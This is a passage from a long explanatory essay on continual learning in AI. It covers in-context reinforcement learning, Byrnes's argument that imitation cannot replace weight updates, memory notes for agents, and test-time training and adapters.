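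### Training a network to imitate a learner

The name comes from Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They let standard reinforcement learning algorithms practise on thousands of small tasks and recorded every step, from the clumsy start to the skilled finish. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records, by minimising:

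loss = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here aₜ is the action the learner took at step t, oₜ is what it observed, and hₜ₋₁ is its history of observations, actions and rewards. A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the transformer gives the learner's action a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.9. The recorded learners kept improving, so the transformer could predict their actions well only if it could tell from the history how they would improve next.

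The researchers then fixed the weights and gave the transformer new tasks. Its context window started empty and filled with its own attempts. In one task, it had 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 grid and could observe only its own position. In another, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, whose positions allow 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations. Its training covered fewer than 2,000 of these, but it came close to the best possible score on the rest. In a three-dimensional water maze, using only camera images, it came within 13 per cent of RL², which had trained in the maze itself.

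An identical transformer trained only on expert performances failed to learn most of these tasks. For near-optimal learning, the context window also had to hold between two and four complete episodes.

The transformer learned from fewer attempts than the algorithms it imitated. Those algorithms pooled the practice of many agents running in parallel, but each record followed only one agent, so the records showed more improvement per attempt than the algorithms achieved. The original algorithms still ended up slightly better.

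Critics object that the tasks were too similar to show much. The grid tasks differ only in where the goal is, so a single success in the context window gives the network the answer. A network could do well by returning to where it last found a reward and otherwise wandering. This would also explain why the version trained on expert records failed. Experts nearly always succeed, so their records rarely show how to respond when a reward is missing.

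A bandit experiment with ten options partly answers the objection. The better options were odd-numbered 95 per cent of the time in training and even-numbered 95 per cent of the time in testing. The transformer still did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had imitated, so it must have used the rewards in its window instead of a fixed preference for odd numbers. But the procedure it needed was simple, and even-numbered options had apparently appeared in training, though rarely.

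### Giving a language model its own scores

Laskin and colleagues trained a network specifically for this kind of learning. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary language models could do it without such training. After each attempt, their program added the answer and its score, labeled "Reward", to the prompt and asked the model to try again. In one version, the program alternated between telling the model to try something different and telling it to build on its best answers. In another, the model chose which of the two to do.

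The clearest result came from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the solutions and rated each step from 0 (24 is impossible) to 3 (24 is certain). With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 13 − 9 = 4 deserves a 3 because it leaves 4, 4 and 10, and (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. The step 4 + 9 = 13 deserves a 0 because 10, 13 and 13 can't make 24.

After 50 rounds on 100 problems, the alternating version had solved 90 per cent and the free version 84 per cent. Best-of-N, which makes many separate attempts and picks the best, solved 49 per cent. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own answer in words, solved 47 per cent, and Reflexion, in which it writes a reflection on each attempt, solved 44 per cent. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt so far was correct, so a user with no way to check the answers would do worse.

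The Best-of-N result suggests that part of the gain came from the model seeing its failed attempts, which it could then avoid repeating, with or without scores. A single short attempt succeeded 6 per cent of the time. If every attempt at every problem had that chance independently, 50 attempts would solve 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent, of the problems. Best-of-N solved only about half, so the model must have kept failing on the same problems, perhaps in similar ways.

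Song and colleagues tested how much the scores mattered. Performance fell when they replaced every score with zero and when they kept only the last three attempts. Asking for a different answer each time, without scores, worked considerably worse than the full method. So the scores helped, even though in this game the same model generated them and they added no outside information.

The method also did well on tasks with less clear-cut answers. In a creative writing test, an automatic judge preferred its stories to Reflexion's 59 per cent of the time and to Best-of-N's 94 per cent. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments that supplies its own rewards, it beat the other methods by about 20 per cent.

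Its advantage was less consistent in competition mathematics. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the AIME and on HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Model and test | Base model | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Scored attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
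| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Phi-4, AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

When Qwen3-32B used its reasoning mode, Song and colleagues' method of using scored attempts tied with Reflexion on one test and came slightly behind Self-Refine on the other. These results don't support their claim that the method beat the alternatives in every setting. A reasoning model already checks and revises its work within a single answer, so scores may help it less.

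### Failures of exploration

A learner that only repeats what has worked can miss a better option. Suppose the left option gives a reward 60 per cent of the time and the right one 90 per cent. A model that starts on the left will come to estimate that option's value at about 0.60. If it assumes a value of 0.50 for the right option, it may never try it, and over 100 trials it would get about 30 fewer rewards than by always choosing the right option.

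According to Song and colleagues, language models in earlier bandit studies often needed artificial help and still did worse than standard algorithms. Their own experiments don't show that this problem has been solved, because the tasks apparently needed little deliberate exploration. Always telling the model to build on its best answers worked about as well as alternating that instruction with one to explore.

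The way reasoning models are usually trained may be part of the cause. The small networks that learned to pick the informative option in an 11-option bandit were rewarded over a whole series of choices. Basic GRPO scores each answer separately, so a poor answer gets no credit for making the next one much better, and the reward doesn't encourage a model to try it.

### How fixed weights could carry out learning

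Attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, can do the same calculation as a weight update. In 2022 von Oswald and colleagues showed this for a simplified form of attention. Suppose a learner has to predict y from x as y = wx, and has seen several pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts w to reduce the errors:

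w ← w + η Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. If w starts at zero, one step gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × x)

Attention can calculate this from the examples in the window without storing w. It compares x with each earlier xᵢ and adds up the yᵢ, weighting each by how well its xᵢ matches x.

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.1, the prediction for x = 3 is 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3, although the right answer is 6. A second layer can carry out another step, which raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third can raise it to 5.25. The construction proves that fixed weights can run a short learning procedure on whatever is in the window, but not that a commercial language model does so. The procedure also learns from correct answers, not rewards, and needs a layer for every step, whereas training a network can take millions of steps.

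More direct evidence about reward comes from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, three simple reinforcement learning tasks in its context window, and it could solve them. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's activity into many features of which only a few are active at once. Some of the features closely matched temporal difference errors, the form of reward prediction error that applies when a reward may come later:

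error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the predicted future reward in a situation, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. If γ is 1 and a model moves from a situation worth 0.4 to one worth 0.9 with no immediate reward, the error is +0.5.

When Demircan and colleagues intervened on these features, they found that the model used them to calculate errors and the values of actions, so the resemblance is more than chance. This is surprising because the model had only learned to predict text. But the tasks were simple, and the result can't show that such errors guide a model through long reasoning. Unlike a dopamine burst, which can permanently alter a synapse, these errors affect only the activity that follows.

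Song and colleagues looked for traces of reward in Qwen3-32B during the writing task. In 597 of 2,048 attention heads (units that each carry out one attention operation), attention to an earlier answer varied significantly with its score. Chance would produce about 102. This correlation shows that the model registers the scores but not how it uses them.

### Byrnes's argument that imitation can't replace weight updates

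Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that these results fall far short of what he calls "real" continual learning. His standard examples are human brains and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Such learners can start with almost no skill and become experts, build each new idea on earlier ones, and discover things nobody has shown them. He thinks AI researchers too often treat continual learning as a problem of preventing information loss, when building new knowledge is harder.

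Byrnes asks readers to imagine a transformer trained to predict the moves of a deep Q network as the network learns the Atari game Breakout. A deep Q network estimates the value of each possible move and adjusts its weights after prediction errors. After a million steps, the transformer's own weights are frozen. Byrnes expects the transformer to imitate the kinds of play it has seen, but not to keep improving over the next 10 million moves until it plays better than the network ever did in the training data.

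An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, including the teacher's learning algorithm, and run the right one. Training can only turn a real transformer into the fixed network that best matches the teacher's behaviour. That network would then have to reproduce, through its activity alone, the effect of millions of weight changes in another network. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what those changes would do is to make them. But a system that makes them is running the learning algorithm itself, so it no longer relies on imitation.

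Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model may be good at imitating Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that is in the training data. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the process that changes Joe, at least not well enough to imitate him through years of developing a field that didn't exist before.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show how large he thinks the difference is. A datacentre full of geniuses spends the equivalent of 100 years sealed off from the world. If the geniuses learn as humans do, they should emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes thinks language models with fixed weights would not, however long their context windows. He allows that future models might match what the humans could do in one minute, since people can't develop many new concepts in that time either.

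In the second, a model receives a large textbook about a science unlike anything in its training data. Byrnes predicts that it could not understand, criticise and extend the field from the textbook alone. In a more specific version, developers remove everything related to linear algebra from the training data and then put linear algebra textbooks in the context window. A sentence about matrices makes sense only to a reader who knows about row operations, and each of those ideas depends on others. A human student's synapses would change over weeks of study until she could understand the sentences.

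Byrnes says nobody has done the linear algebra experiment. As indirect evidence, he cites the billions of dollars companies spend on training data and the trouble models have with large, unusual private codebases. Both facts fit his view but have other explanations. Better training data would be valuable even if models learned well from context, and an unusual codebase may reflect decisions that nobody documented.

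His original argument was about imitation, so it did not directly cover reasoning models, which are also trained with reinforcement learning. In later replies, he extended it to any method that trains a model to imitate a long learning process with its weights fixed. He doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or can't lead to superintelligence. He expects somebody to invent a system that keeps learning by changing its weights.

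### Longer windows

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks continual learning may not be a separate problem. In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that a new employee can become far more valuable after six months in a job. According to Ray Data Co's summary, *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”* (2026), Amodei replied that in programming, the codebase already contains much of what the employee would learn, and a model with a million-token context window can read it in seconds. He conceded that learning from context is weaker and shorter-lived than human learning on the job, but he expected scaling to close the gap.

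If a worker reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day, a context window of a million tokens would hold about 33 days of that text, and a window of 15 million would hold 500. A window that long is a serious answer to the problem of lost information, at least in jobs that people do mostly in text. It meets Byrnes's objection only if a model can also turn 500 days of records into skills it didn't have before. He compares the proposal to giving a 15-year-old excellent notes and expecting the result to match 20 years of work in a field.

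Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is even more optimistic. Transformer quotes his prediction that scaling will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues only that language models could transform the world without continual learning. Byrnes could accept that, since a model can be very useful without inventing a science.

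### Learning as Bayesian inference

Another reply starts from the idea that learning in context approximates Bayesian inference. Training gives a model a range of hypotheses about what kind of task it might face, and the context tells it which are likely:

P(hypothesis | context) ∝ P(context | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

Suppose a model initially puts the odds that a rule is true at 1 to 999, and each example is twice as likely if the rule is true as if it is false. After ten examples, the odds have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the rule is slightly more likely than not. This explains how a few examples can have a large effect without changing the model's weights. On this view, a large enough model with enough context should be able to learn almost anything its architecture can represent.

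Byrnes replies that inference can only choose among hypotheses the model can already consider. If the rule starts with a probability of zero, multiplying by 1,024 leaves it at zero. His objection therefore depends on how far a model can get by combining ideas it already has. A new science usually reuses much old mathematics, so the hypothesis may be closer to what the model already knows than Byrnes assumes. The Bayesian description can't resolve this because it doesn't specify which hypotheses training has made available.

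### Writing out intermediate steps

The most detailed dispute is about how many steps a transformer can take in sequence. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Layer 4 can use what layer 3 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 40 computed. Byrnes argues that a model therefore can't understand eigenvectors, a concept in linear algebra, if doing so requires building more new concepts in sequence than its layers allow.

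Defenders of language models reply that a model can write down what its last layers have worked out and then read it back in through its first layers. If it discovers a helpful way to think about matrices, it can explain this in simple words and build on the explanation in later steps. Writing thousands of tokens allows far more sequential steps than the layers alone, and reinforcement could teach a model to write explanations it can easily use. The model also stores activity from earlier text, which influences later processing much as changed weights would.

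Byrnes answers that the model's own notes are just more textbook pages. If the model couldn't follow the original explanation with fixed weights, he sees no reason it would follow its own. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a good explanation can reduce the reader's work. But written words also carry much less information than the activity that produced them, and it's unclear whether training would find a way to write such explanations for concepts as interdependent as those of linear algebra.

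### Stores of knowledge

A model can also look things up in an external store, such as a database of textbooks. Byrnes illustrates the limits of this by imagining a man from 30,000 BC who has 1,000 modern textbooks and has to design a cheaper laser sensor. The man looks up the safety limit for a pulsed laser but doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is. He would need years of study before he could use the books.

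One objection is that a language model starts with far more knowledge than this man, and that textbooks explain how facts fit together. Byrnes agrees that models know what lasers are, but he thinks they would be in the man's position with the science of 2100, as would a modern person at first. The person could study until the books made sense, whereas a store that only supplies text does not change the model's ability to understand it.

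### Tests with new material

Song and colleagues ran a small test of whether a model can learn something absent from its training. They asked it to reconstruct the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training data ended, and scored each attempt by its overlap with the real abstract. With its scored attempts in context, the model kept improving over 200 rounds, while Best-of-N and Reflexion soon stopped improving. The model did get information from the scores that it couldn't have remembered. But the scores showed how close each attempt was to the answer, so the model didn't have to understand a new idea. The overlap was also measured by recall, which doesn't penalise extra words, so some of the gain could have come from including more guesses.

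Google researchers ran a test closer to Byrnes's textbook in their work on Nested Learning, a design in which parts of a network update at different speeds. Models had to learn from context to translate two languages with little written material, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, they lost much of their ability in the first language after moving on to the second. Adding parts that could change their weights restored most of that ability. This supports Byrnes's view that weight changes do something that context doesn't, but the evidence comes from small research models and only covers languages, which share a great deal with those a model already knows.

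Better tests would measure improvement directly. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains that standard benchmarks measure how capable an AI agent is but not how much it learns. Byrnes has proposed testing Algorithm Distillation by ending the training records well before the teacher reaches its best performance, then checking whether the transformer surpasses the best performance in those records. Laskin and colleagues used records that ran until the teachers had mastered their tasks, so their results can't show whether the network learned how to improve or learned what good play looks like.

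### Disagreements about facts and about words

The linear algebra experiment could help show whether a model with fixed weights could extend a science from a textbook. Whether a longer context window can replace months of experience in a job is also an empirical question, and the answer may differ between jobs.

Other disagreements are about what counts as learning. Byrnes denies that a model learns when it spends several hours finding its way around an unfamiliar codebase. He compares it to a person who has read code day and night for 100 years and only has to recombine what they know. Someone else could watch the same model improve during those hours and call that learning. Transformer's definition of learning agrees with Byrnes's view. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, without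 specifying how it improves.

Song and colleagues also judge by behaviour. They call the process reinforcement learning if a model uses reward, improves with experience and gets worse without the scores. That is reasonable for their experiments, but the same term then covers both finding a better solution to one puzzle and building expertise over 20 years. Nobody disputes that a model with fixed weights can improve its solution to a puzzle, but there is still no evidence that it can build expertise over decades.

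### Answers to the six questions

1. Does reward drive the change? It can. Models improved less when researchers removed the scores, although some of the benefit came from seeing earlier attempts.

2. How soon after the outcome does the change come? On the next attempt, which is as fast as the prefrontal network's adaptation.

3. Does the change last without re-reading? No. It depends on text in the window and disappears with it.

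4. Does it alter which thought comes next? Yes, within the current task. Whether it can produce concepts that training didn't prepare is the main point in dispute.

5. Can later learning build on earlier learning without loss? To some extent, while the earlier attempts remain in the window. In the translation test, a second language interfered with the first.

6. Does the change come from the learner's own experience? The attempts are the model's own, but it interprets them with weights that come from pooled experience.

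## Notes that carry lessons from one session to the next

An agent (a language model that acts through software tools) can carry some of what it learns in its context window into a later session by writing a note and reading it then. Many chatbots already save notes about a user's preferences, but lessons drawn from success or failure more closely resemble the brain's learning. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026, *Learning on the Job*) tested whether such lessons could improve agents whose weights stay fixed. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested.

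### The cycle in a simulated bank

The agent served customers of a simulated bank, with another language model playing the customers. It could search about 700 policy documents and use tools to change the bank's records. An attempt succeeded only if the records ended up exactly right. The best published models succeed about 25 per cent of the time, and only about 40 per cent even when given the crucial documents.

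Suppose a customer reports a stolen card and mentions a flight on Friday. The agent orders a standard replacement, but the bank's policy calls for an express one, so the attempt fails. After the conversation, the agent receives feedback and writes a rule in a fixed form: WHEN a customer reports a stolen card and is about to travel, THEN order an express replacement. It saves the rule with a question that a future agent might ask. When a similar case comes up, the agent searches the saved rules, finds this one and orders the express card.

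The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agent could search the policy documents but kept no notes. In the second, it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do. In the third, it also received the correct series of actions after a failure. In each condition, the agent attempted all 97 tasks once in each of four rounds. The researchers tested Mistral Large, a model with publicly available weights, in all three conditions. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, in only the first and third because of the cost.

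| Model and condition | Average success (%) | Solved in round 1 | Solved in round 4 | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no notes | 6.4 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Mistral, success or failure only | 10.3 | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Mistral, with corrections | 17.0 | 9 | 23 | 32 |
| Sonnet, no notes | 24.8 | 22 | 24 | 40 |
| Sonnet, with corrections | 39.7 | 26 | 48 | 62 |

The agents with notes started at about the same level as those without, then did better. Only the notes carried over from one round to the next, so they are the likely cause. Even feedback limited to success or failure helped Mistral, though the gain of 3.9 percentage points is uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 7.2). Each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always correct, which it wouldn't be with real customers.

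### Tasks that did not improve

Even with corrections, the models still failed most of the tasks they had failed without notes. Mistral never solved 62 of its 84, and Sonnet never solved 29 of its 57. Seventeen tasks went unsolved in every run of both models. This is striking because the agent received the right actions after every failure and then tried the same task again. Each note had to state one decisive rule, which may be too little for a task that needs a long series of correct actions.

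The successes were also less consistent than the totals suggest. With corrections, Mistral solved 22 tasks that it had never solved without notes, but it solved 13 of them only once in four rounds. It solved three in the first round, before it had a note about them. Only four showed the hoped-for pattern of a failure followed by three successes. Sonnet's results are more convincing. After solving a task, Sonnet solved it again in the next round 83 per cent of the time with corrections, compared with 70 per cent without notes.

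Sonnet failed all four rounds with corrections on six tasks that it had solved at least once without notes. Chance could explain five of these failures, since Sonnet had solved those tasks only once without notes. Chance is a less likely explanation for the sixth, which Sonnet had solved three times out of four without notes and every time when it read Mistral's notes instead of its own. One of Sonnet's own notes may have misled it on that task.

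The lessons also did little for other tasks. By the end of the first round the store held lessons from nearly all the tasks, yet the agents did barely better in that round than agents without notes. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. They argue that the agents did not simply look up stored answers, since the simulated customers behaved differently each time and the agents had to recognise the situation. That is fair, but a corrected note contained the right actions word for word, which is much closer to an answer than to a better way of thinking.

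### Two systems that store strategies

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, aimed for more general lessons. They gave agents a stream of different tasks, so a note could help only if it applied beyond the task that produced it. After each attempt, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded and wrote up to three notes. For the next task, the system retrieved the notes from the most similar earlier one. In one example, the task was to find the date of a customer's first purchase. An agent without notes looked only at recent orders and gave the latest date, while an agent with notes from earlier tasks went through the full order history and found the right date.

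Saved lessons raised the success rate on 684 web tasks from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7 to 46.3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In software repair, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.6 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 3.4. On shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the success rate from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent.

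In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an agent keeps all its notes in a "playbook" that it reads with each task. The same model attempts the task, reviews the attempt and edits the playbook. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email, DeepSeek-V3.1's score rose from 42.4 to 56.1 per cent. The model never saw the correct answers and relied on signals such as whether its code ran. It reached 59.5 per cent with a playbook prepared in advance on practice tasks.

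The system edits notes individually because rewriting the whole store can destroy it. In an older system, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy dropped from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the model achieved without notes.

Both teams tested their own methods. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 memory methods, including these two, using the same underlying model. Notes about how to carry out tasks helped when the stored experience matched the structure of the new task, but no type of memory worked well everywhere. The researchers also found that memory helped most on difficult tasks. In one dataset, however, they labelled tasks as hard if the model had scored badly on them without memory. Some of those low scores were probably bad luck and would have improved on a second attempt even without memory.

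### Three ways to lose a lesson

The cycle can break down if the agent starts with the wrong diagnosis. In the stolen card example, an agent that learns only that it failed might blame the replacement instead of the slow delivery, and warn future agents not to replace stolen cards. The agent can also misjudge why it succeeded. Tablan and colleagues had to tell their agent that its last action was often not what had solved the problem, and gave it a list of the actions that had changed the bank's records. A brain faces the same problem of assigning credit when a reward follows several decisions.

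Occasional errors in feedback seem to do limited damage. Ouyang and colleagues' automatic judge was right only 72.7 per cent of the time on shopping tasks, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent led to similar results. Persistently poor feedback does more damage. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the correct answers in a financial labelling test, the agent had no reliable sign of whether it was right, and using notes lowered its accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent.

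An agent may also fail to find a good note. In the bank, the agent had to choose to search, and its query had to resemble the note. If the customer said "my wallet is gone", a search might not turn up the rule about stolen cards. Results also depend on the search software. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) changed only the embedding model, the component that measures how similar two texts are, and accuracy on 500 questions about past chats shifted by 6.2 percentage points. Retrieving more notes doesn't always help. In Ouyang and colleagues' shopping tasks, success fell from 49.7 per cent with notes from one past task to 44.4 per cent with notes from four.

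Finally, the agent may read the note and not act on it. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 recorded attempts to repair software by agents using three memory systems. Success rates were within 0.4 percentage points of those without memory. Most of the notes that reached the agents were irrelevant, and the agents did not use 51 to 80 per cent of the relevant ones, depending on the system. When agents acted on a note, it helped far more often than it misled them.

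Ignoring some of those notes probably did no harm, because in two of the systems most of what the agent received repeated text it could already see. The ratings also came from a language model, which had to infer from an agent's later actions whether a note had influenced it. Still, the study shows that giving an agent a relevant lesson isn't enough to change what it does.

### What reward contributes

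Each system uses reward differently. In ReasoningBank, the verdict determines whether the model writes a strategy or a warning, but every note stays in the store. Agentic Context Engineering counts how often the agent has marked each note as helpful or harmful, and can remove the harmful ones. In Spark, the agent rates the notes it retrieved, and a note that supported a failed action gets a bad rating. These ratings contribute to a measure of trust that helps rank notes in later searches.

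Spark's ranking is the closest equivalent here to the brain's trained gate, because past outcomes affect which items reach the context window. Tablan and colleagues did not test the ratings separately, so it is unclear how much they helped.

Ratings can easily give credit to a useless note. Suppose an agent reads a note before 100 tasks and succeeds on 80. The note looks valuable, but the agent might have succeeded on 80 without it. What matters is the difference:

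value of a note = success rate with the note − success rate without it

Here the difference is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. This subtraction serves the same purpose as subtracting the expected reward in a prediction error. Xu and colleagues describe Causal Memory Policy, which estimates a note's value by randomly varying which notes an agent sees. This takes many attempts, which is a problem for notes about rare events.

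### A note compared with a habit

An agent whose notes recommend checking its work has to find and read that advice each time, whereas R1-Zero checked its work without a reminder. Tablan and colleagues added a reminder to the first customer message in each conversation, telling the agent to search its notes and to reread any verified rule before an important action. In a test on AppWorld, Zhang and colleagues' playbook increased the text that the model read per task from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000, although software that reuses already processed text can greatly reduce the extra processing. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a growing store of notes eventually outgrows the model's context window.

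A note can take effect after a single experience, and a person can read it, correct it or delete it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could help companies comply with privacy laws or remove outdated advice. Correcting notes automatically is harder. In another part of *EvoMemBench*, Wang and colleagues tested nine other memory methods on questions that required combining several facts, some of which had changed. With the best method, the model answered 7 per cent correctly, compared with 10 per cent when it read the original text.

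One model can also use another's notes, whereas a brain cannot copy its habits to another brain. Mistral's average success rose to 28.9 per cent with Sonnet's notes, compared with 17.0 per cent with its own. This comparison slightly favours Sonnet's notes, because Sonnet's store was full from the start and Mistral's began empty. But even in its last round with its own notes, Mistral solved only 23.7 per cent of the tasks, so the quality of those notes probably limited its success. Sonnet also improved with Mistral's notes, from 24.8 to 31.4 per cent.

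A model's policy for whether to search for a note and whether to follow it is in its weights, which the notes don't change. A model that tends to ignore advice in its context window will keep doing so, however many failures result. Adding a note with an instruction to follow the notes might not help, because the model might ignore that instruction too.

### Answers to the six questions

1. Does reward drive the change? Partly. Outcomes determine what the agent writes and, in some systems, which notes it keeps or sees first. Corrections helped more than a bare verdict, and they are instruction rather than reward.

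2. How soon after the outcome does the change come? The agent can write the note as soon as an attempt ends and use it on the next one.

3. Does the change last without re-reading? No. The note lasts, but it has no effect until the agent retrieves it.

4. Does it alter which thought comes next? It can, if the agent reads the note and follows it. Agents often don't.

5. Can later learning build on earlier learning without loss? Adding a note needn't erase another, but rewriting can destroy a store, and extra notes can get in the way. In the bank, lessons from one task did little for others.

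6. Does the change come from the learner's own experience? It can come from one agent's own attempts, and other agents and models can share the result.

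## Changing the weights at test time

Taking notes doesn't change an agent's weights, so some researchers have tried changing the weights while a model is in use. Test-time training updates some or all of a model's weights on the material or problem it is handling. "Test time" is the period after ordinary training, when a model is given new inputs. Some methods train the model to predict text, and others train it with a reward. The reward methods are closer to what dopamine does, but the prediction methods show more clearly what it takes to store something in the weights quickly.

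### A model that learns as it reads

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built network layers whose memory is itself a small model, which trains a little further on each piece of text the network reads. Later work by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, applied the idea to a transformer's own layers. In its simplest form, their model predicts each token before reading it and then adjusts its weights:

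Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here W stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and ℓₜ for the loss on token t. The gradient ∇ℓₜ is the direction of weight change that increases the loss fastest, so subtracting it reduces the loss. The rule resembles the one in the juice example, but the error is in predicting the next word instead of a reward.

Suppose a novel mentions that Anna's dog is called Pilot. If the model gives "Pilot" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. An update to the weights might raise that probability to 0.05 and reduce the loss to 3.0. Fifty pages later, the sentence may be too far back for the model's attention to reach, but the changed weights still make the model more likely to predict "Pilot" as the dog's name.

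Updating an ordinary model in this way helps very little. Tandon and colleagues showed this with a toy network that had no attention and so could remember earlier words only by changing its weights. Letting it update improved it slightly, but it did almost as well as a network with full attention when they had also trained its starting weights for the purpose. They let the network update itself on each training text, then adjusted the starting weights to make its predictions during those updates more accurate. As in meta-reinforcement learning, a slow process shapes a fast learner, but here the fast learner changes its weights, and neither process uses reward.

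The full model combines these updates with attention to the last 8,000 tokens. It updates once per 1,000 tokens, because updates based on single tokens are slow and unstable. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each has a fixed layer beside it to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

With 3 billion weights and texts of 128,000 tokens, this model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was bad at remembering details. It found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for full attention. Tandon and colleagues compare it to a person who remembers the intuition from a lecture years ago but not the lecturer's first word.

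The model also has no gate, so it trains on whatever it reads, whether or not the text is worth remembering. Tandon and colleagues suggest that it could train on a filtered or rephrased version of the text, which might protect its memory much as gates do in recurrent networks, but they leave this for future work.

The changes last for one text, and the model starts the next one from its original weights. They work more like a very long working memory than like the lasting changes that dopamine is thought to make. Google's Hope, a design presented in *Nested Learning* (2025), updates at a wider range of speeds. It combines a small memory that adapts quickly, by a complex rule, with a series of larger blocks that use a simpler rule and update at different frequencies. One block might update every few hundred tokens and another every hundred thousand. Blocks like these restored the first language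 in the Manchu and Kalamang test. They give a language model a form of memory that lasts longer than activations but is less permanent than fixed weights, similar to short-lived synaptic changes in the brain.

### Turning a document into an adapter

A document can also go into a small add-on to frozen weights, like the ones developers can train for each customer. One type, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, changes a layer's weights W to

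W′ = W + αBA

where B and A are two thin matrices and α sets the strength of the change. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has 4 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A have 2,000 × 8 numbers each, or 32,000 in total.

In context distillation, a model with the document in its context window teaches a copy that can't see it. Training adjusts the copy to minimise

KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) )

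where c is the document, x a question about it, y an answer, p the original model and p′ the adapted copy. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. The copy has then learned to answer as if it were reading the document.

This normally requires a new round of training for every document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids that with a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. After being trained on many documents, the hypernetwork can read a new one and produce an adapter in a single pass.

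They tested the method on Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. On a sample of 100 items from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the adapted model reached 87 per cent of the score the same model got with the passage in its prompt. The hypernetwork took less than a tenth of a second per passage. Ordinary context distillation, using 100 practice questions for each passage, took more than ten minutes per passage and reached 65 per cent. In another test, the adapted model could recall a number hidden in about 40,000 tokens of text, although the original can read only 8,000 at a time.

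Charakorn and colleagues suspect that their hypernetwork changes the weights as if every later question will be about the document. That is reasonable in these tests, where one document is loaded and all the questions are about it, but a model with hundreds of documents in its weights would have to identify which ones were relevant.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies a similar method to a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights. The model used an adapter made from a document it could no longer see, and predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9 per cent of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This test measures how well the model can recite the document, and the developers don't yet know whether such adapters help with real tasks.

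An adapter is a file, so an operator can save, reload or delete it. Once it is loaded, the model can use it without rereading anything, but a person or program still has to load the right one, as with notes. Adapters might help when agents read notes and then ignore them, since a lesson in the weights affects how the model processes every input. *vSFT* (2026) describes a similar system that repeatedly turns a supervisor's written comments into changes to an agent's weights.

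### Agreement as a reward

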